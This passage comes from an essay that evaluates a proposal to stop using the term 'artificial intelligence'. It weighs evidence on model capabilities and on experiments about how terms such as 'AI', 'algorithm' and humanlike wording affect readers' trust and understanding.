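The work that models can do is stronger evidence against Tucker. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by the evaluator METR (2025), measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of task models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have improved considerably since both results.

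Describing only the mechanism can now lead readers to underestimate a system, the opposite of what Tucker feared. Brookings explains that language models produce "the next most likely output" from patterns in their training data. That description also fits the suggestions above a phone's keyboard, and it would not lead a reader to expect a gold-medal score in mathematics. In Tucker's example of face recognition, explaining how the software works also tells the reader what it is for. That isn't true of a general-purpose model, and a manager deciding whether to let one edit the company's records needs to know what it can do. Tucker's rule on specificity would be better if it also required writers to describe a system's capabilities.

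This makes "AI" a better name for the strongest models, but not for a spam filter or a benefits score sold under the same label. Bender described how such products borrow prestige from chatbots, and if anything that prestige has grown. A reader would learn far more from "Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the payroll program under an engineer's supervision" than from "AI rewrote the program." The longer sentence does make Claude the subject of the verb, which Tucker's fourth rule forbids, but it also mentions the engineer.

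The best reply to the argument from capability concerns responsibility. Rehak holds that nobody should attribute responsibility to these systems, but he relies partly on the claim that a neural network would never simply refuse to cooperate, and chatbots now refuse requests every day. As with EPIC's case for liability, the reply is stronger without claims about what machines cannot do. If the rewritten payroll program exposed employees' data, the employees would want to know who released it and what testing came first, and Claude's skill would not settle either question.

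The more capable a program is, the more care the people responsible for it owe. A hospital that gives a highly capable program access to patient records has more to guard against than one that installs a spam filter. A journalist investigating a breach would need to report what the program could do as well as who gave it access.

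## What studies show about the effect of these words on readers

Tucker assumes that the term "artificial intelligence" makes readers understand a technology less and defer to it more. People who would keep the term assume that readers can understand a good explanation that uses it. Researchers can test both assumptions, and a few have come close.

### The interviews behind Tucker's essay

Tucker took her evidence about the public from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people reason about social issues and advises advocates on wording. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 interviews by the institute's researchers. Interviewees said that data is "fed" into AI and that AI "spits out" results, but they had little idea what happened in between. They also treated prediction as "divination," as if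 software could see a crime or a case of child abuse before it happened. One person suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could watch them around the clock.

Tucker concluded that people don't know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are. The interviews support the first conclusion well, since participants thought of Alexa and Fitbit watches as AI but overlooked Google's search engine. The interviews only partly support the second. Participants thought AI was superior when they took intelligence to mean storing information, but they preferred people when they took it to mean creativity and feeling. One participant thought the idea of robots caring for children or the sick was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water."

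The FrameWorks Institute interviewed 25 people for about two hours each in October 2020, and acknowledges that this is too few to be statistically representative. Long, open conversations can bring out assumptions that a questionnaire would miss. But the interviewers asked everyone about artificial intelligence, and nobody discussed the same systems under another name, so the interviews can't show whether the term caused the belief in divination. The word "prediction" may have contributed, since Conklin and colleagues advise explaining it as a forecast, like a weather forecast. They also advise saying what "AI" means each time, and don't suggest dropping the term.

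Tucker also claims that writers now routinely describe machines as thinking. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, examined this by searching more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for words such as "thinks," "knows" and "understands" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT," according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. To their surprise, journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms, News From The States reports, and in context even "learns" did not always describe the technology as a person. Tucker's list of verbs also includes "predicting" and "recognizing," which are probably more common than "thinks" in news about software, so she could still be right about those. Counting verbs also can't show how readers interpret them.

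### Ten terms for one kind of system

To test how these words affect readers, researchers have to change only the words. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) did this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, in two experiments with English speakers, most of them in Britain.

In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, with no description of a system, and rated it on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" had the highest average for humanlike qualities such as having intentions or beliefs, but that average was 2.39, below the midpoint, and "decision support system" averaged 2.33. Participants also rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "algorithm," "automated system" or "machine learning," but slightly less competent than "computer program" and "computer." Bender and Inie, who seem to have this research in mind when they call the term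 particularly problematic, mention only comparisons with terms that scored lower.

The Privacy Center often writes "algorithm" or "algorithmic" where others would write "AI." Participants rated "algorithm" as less humanlike than "AI," but not as significantly simpler or easier for people to control. If the problem with "artificial intelligence" is that it discourages people from trying to understand a technology, "algorithm" may not be much better.

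The same participants then judged whether the system they had read about would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks. Their ratings did not differ significantly by term but varied greatly by task, and were far higher for identifying faces than for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a person may have led participants to treat every term as simply "not a human." Another possibility is that "artificial intelligence" sounds impressive in general but has little effect when people consider a particular task. This second explanation would weaken Tucker's claim that the term encourages deference.

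In the second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, software assigned him a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance at a customer service center from recordings of his calls. The researchers varied only what they called the software, except that some participants read about a human manager instead. The table gives average ratings for the six terms that appeared in both experiments. The last two columns concern the evaluation of Chris's calls.

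| Term | Humanlike (1–5) | Competent (1–5) | Fair to Chris (1–7) | Trust in the evaluation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 3.00 | 2.48 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.15 | 2.66 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.38 | 3.04 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 3.41 | 2.77 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 4.05 | 3.67 |

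Of the six terms, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and thought it least fair. It scored statistically significantly lower than "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" on both measures, and lower than "robot" on trust. All six terms scored much lower than the human manager, who was rated 5.80 for fairness.

These results are awkward for the pledge because the Center's booklet on Whole Foods describes managers using software to check on workers, which is close to Chris's situation. If the results carry over, readers would object less to "algorithmic control" than to "control by AI." Tucker could reasonably reply that she wants readers to understand the technology, and that someone who objects only because of the word "AI" has understood very little. But she would then be giving up the idea that the word makes people defer.

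No term reliably makes software look better. When the software only assigned maintenance work, average fairness ratings for all six terms fell between 5.56 and 5.91, and "sophisticated statistical model" rated lowest. "Sophisticated" is a word of praise, which may explain part of that term's advantage in the other task. On a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just, the terms made no difference.

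The participants rated brief fictional scenarios, and Langer and colleagues did not measure what anyone did afterward. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so people may associate different things with "AI" now. Langer and colleagues expect the term to matter less when readers learn how a company trained a system or how accurate it is. Writers who follow Tucker's rule on specificity would give much of that information, so the ban on "AI" may matter least in writing that follows her other rules.

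### Humanlike and plain descriptions

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) cites Tucker's pledge among the arguments that led to its test of whether humanlike wording makes people trust a product. The researchers, who included Bender, showed 954 people eight pairs of invented products and asked them to choose one from each pair. One product in each pair, selected at random, had a humanlike description and the other had a plain one. For example, a restaurant app either "understands your dining preferences" or "creates a model of your dining inclinations."

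When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51 percent to 49 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven (p = .14). The result was similar when people were asked which product would give its users better output.

Wording seemed to matter for some products. People were more willing to trust recommendation apps and personal assistants when the descriptions were humanlike. In the first of two rounds, they preferred plain descriptions of military drones. The researchers ran dozens of comparisons, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

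Bender and Inie wrote two years later that anthropomorphizing language "promotes misplaced trust." Their experiment found no such effect overall, but its design could easily have missed a small one. People had to choose between different products, and their comments suggest that they mostly compared the products themselves. One person preferred the restaurant app to a stock-trading app because less was at stake. Others distrusted both products and picked the one they distrusted less, so a preference for one description doesn't show that anyone trusted the product.

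The experiment also tested the word "AI" only incidentally. Every participant read an introduction that called the products "technical systems." But one drone was "AI and ML-powered" in both of its first-round descriptions, and a skin-diagnosis program was called DermAI Scan whichever description people saw. The results are therefore better evidence about humanlike wording in general than about the three terms that Tucker gave up.

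### Readers who did not recognize AI

The humanlike description of Cameron, an invented app for organizing email, said that it ran on "artificial intelligence and machine learning," while the plain one said "automatic pattern matching and machine conditioning," close to Tucker's own "machine training." A participant who chose the plain version wrote that, with personal data, "I'd trust it more than any AI." Another chose a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks," although its description included "weighted networks," the researchers' substitute for that term.

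Inie and colleagues treat these misunderstandings as a risk of plain descriptions, but a third comment suggests that leaving out "AI" can be enough to cause them. Someone wrote "I prefer this to AI" about a program that screens speech for signs of dementia. The humanlike description they had read called the program a "conversation partner" and didn't mention AI, though the description of the competing product did.

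Since comments were optional, nobody knows how common such misunderstandings are. They matter for the pledge because many readers already have opinions about AI, some of them well founded. Several participants worried about biased training data, and one about a legal program making up information. A woman who doesn't want AI reading her email can't act on that preference if she thinks "automatic pattern matching" isn't AI. A company whose customers dislike AI could adopt the Center's vocabulary to keep them from realizing that its products use it.

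"Automatic pattern matching" is too vague to satisfy Tucker's rule on specificity. It would be better to write that a company trained a language model on a large collection of text and that the app sends each email to that model. Some readers would still not connect this with what they have heard about AI. The Center could help them by adding that the company advertises the app as "AI," which arguably would not break the pledge because it is a quotation.

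### Naming people and companies

The best argument for the pledge is that ordinary talk about AI hides who is responsible. None of the experiments described so far covered responsibility. Langer and colleagues even told participants that the software decided "autonomously without human intervention." Inie and colleagues compared descriptions of a truck that "always chooses the most optimal route" and one that "is always sent along" it, but the second description omits who sends it. Across all products with this kind of wording, people chose the humanlike version 633 times and the plain one 606 times when asked about personal trust. The difference was not significant, and trust in a product is a poor guide to whom people would blame if it failed.

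The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing Tucker's fourth rule, that writers should attribute agency to people. The institute wrote short messages about AI and tested them on the public. One explained that people choose and clean the training data, design the program, check that it works and interpret the results. People who read that message were less likely to believe that AI doesn't need humans to function.

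The FrameWorks Institute ran these survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023 with 7,867 American adults. Participants looked at a message for at least thirty seconds and then answered questions, while a control group answered the questions without reading anything. Someone who has just read that there are people behind every AI process will naturally be less inclined to say that AI runs without people, so the result may show little more than that participants remembered the message. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments also can't show whether a sentence with a human subject works better than the same information worded differently.

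All the messages kept the term "AI," and the explanation still had an effect. This gives some support to people who would explain the term and go on using it. The FrameWorks Institute has continued to use it in its guide for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

A pilot survey of 250 people tested definitions of AI as software that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Participants answered nine questions before and after reading a definition, and their answers moved in the direction the researchers wanted. The survey had no comparison group, so answering the same questions twice may account for some of the change. The researchers also counted agreement with "AI can think and reason just like humans can" as a misconception. Someone who thinks today's models do reason could agree that people's answers changed but doubt that their understanding improved.

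The FrameWorks Institute warns that telling people AI isn't conscious could backfire by reinforcing the idea that it is objective and free of error. Langer and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously, since people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" to evaluate Chris more than they trusted "artificial intelligence." A writer who follows Tucker's fourth rule by stressing that software is only a machine may make it sound more impartial than it is. She would also need to say that people chose the data and explain what was wrong with it.

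Naming a human agent, as Tucker wants, might also lead readers to blame only that person, such as a manager who used software to discipline a worker. In the 2020 interviews, participants already tended to blame individual "bad actors" for harm and to overlook companies and how they design their products. Tucker's rule on naming corporations could correct for this. When the institute tested a message about "a handful of powerful companies" that control AI, it helped people think of remedies such as regulating the industry. But the evidence on remedies comes from interviews, and the message named no company.

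None of these researchers tested what happens when a writer names an actual company, or admits that a vendor's secrecy prevents a fuller explanation. Both practices can be justified without an experiment, since a reader can't complain to a company she has never heard of. The word "never" in the fourth rule is harder to justify without evidence. Researchers could show people the same story about a woman who wrongly loses her unemployment benefits. In one version, "the system" would reject her claim, and in a second version, state officials would reject it based on a named contractor's software. They could then ask who should restore her benefits and who should pay for the mistake.
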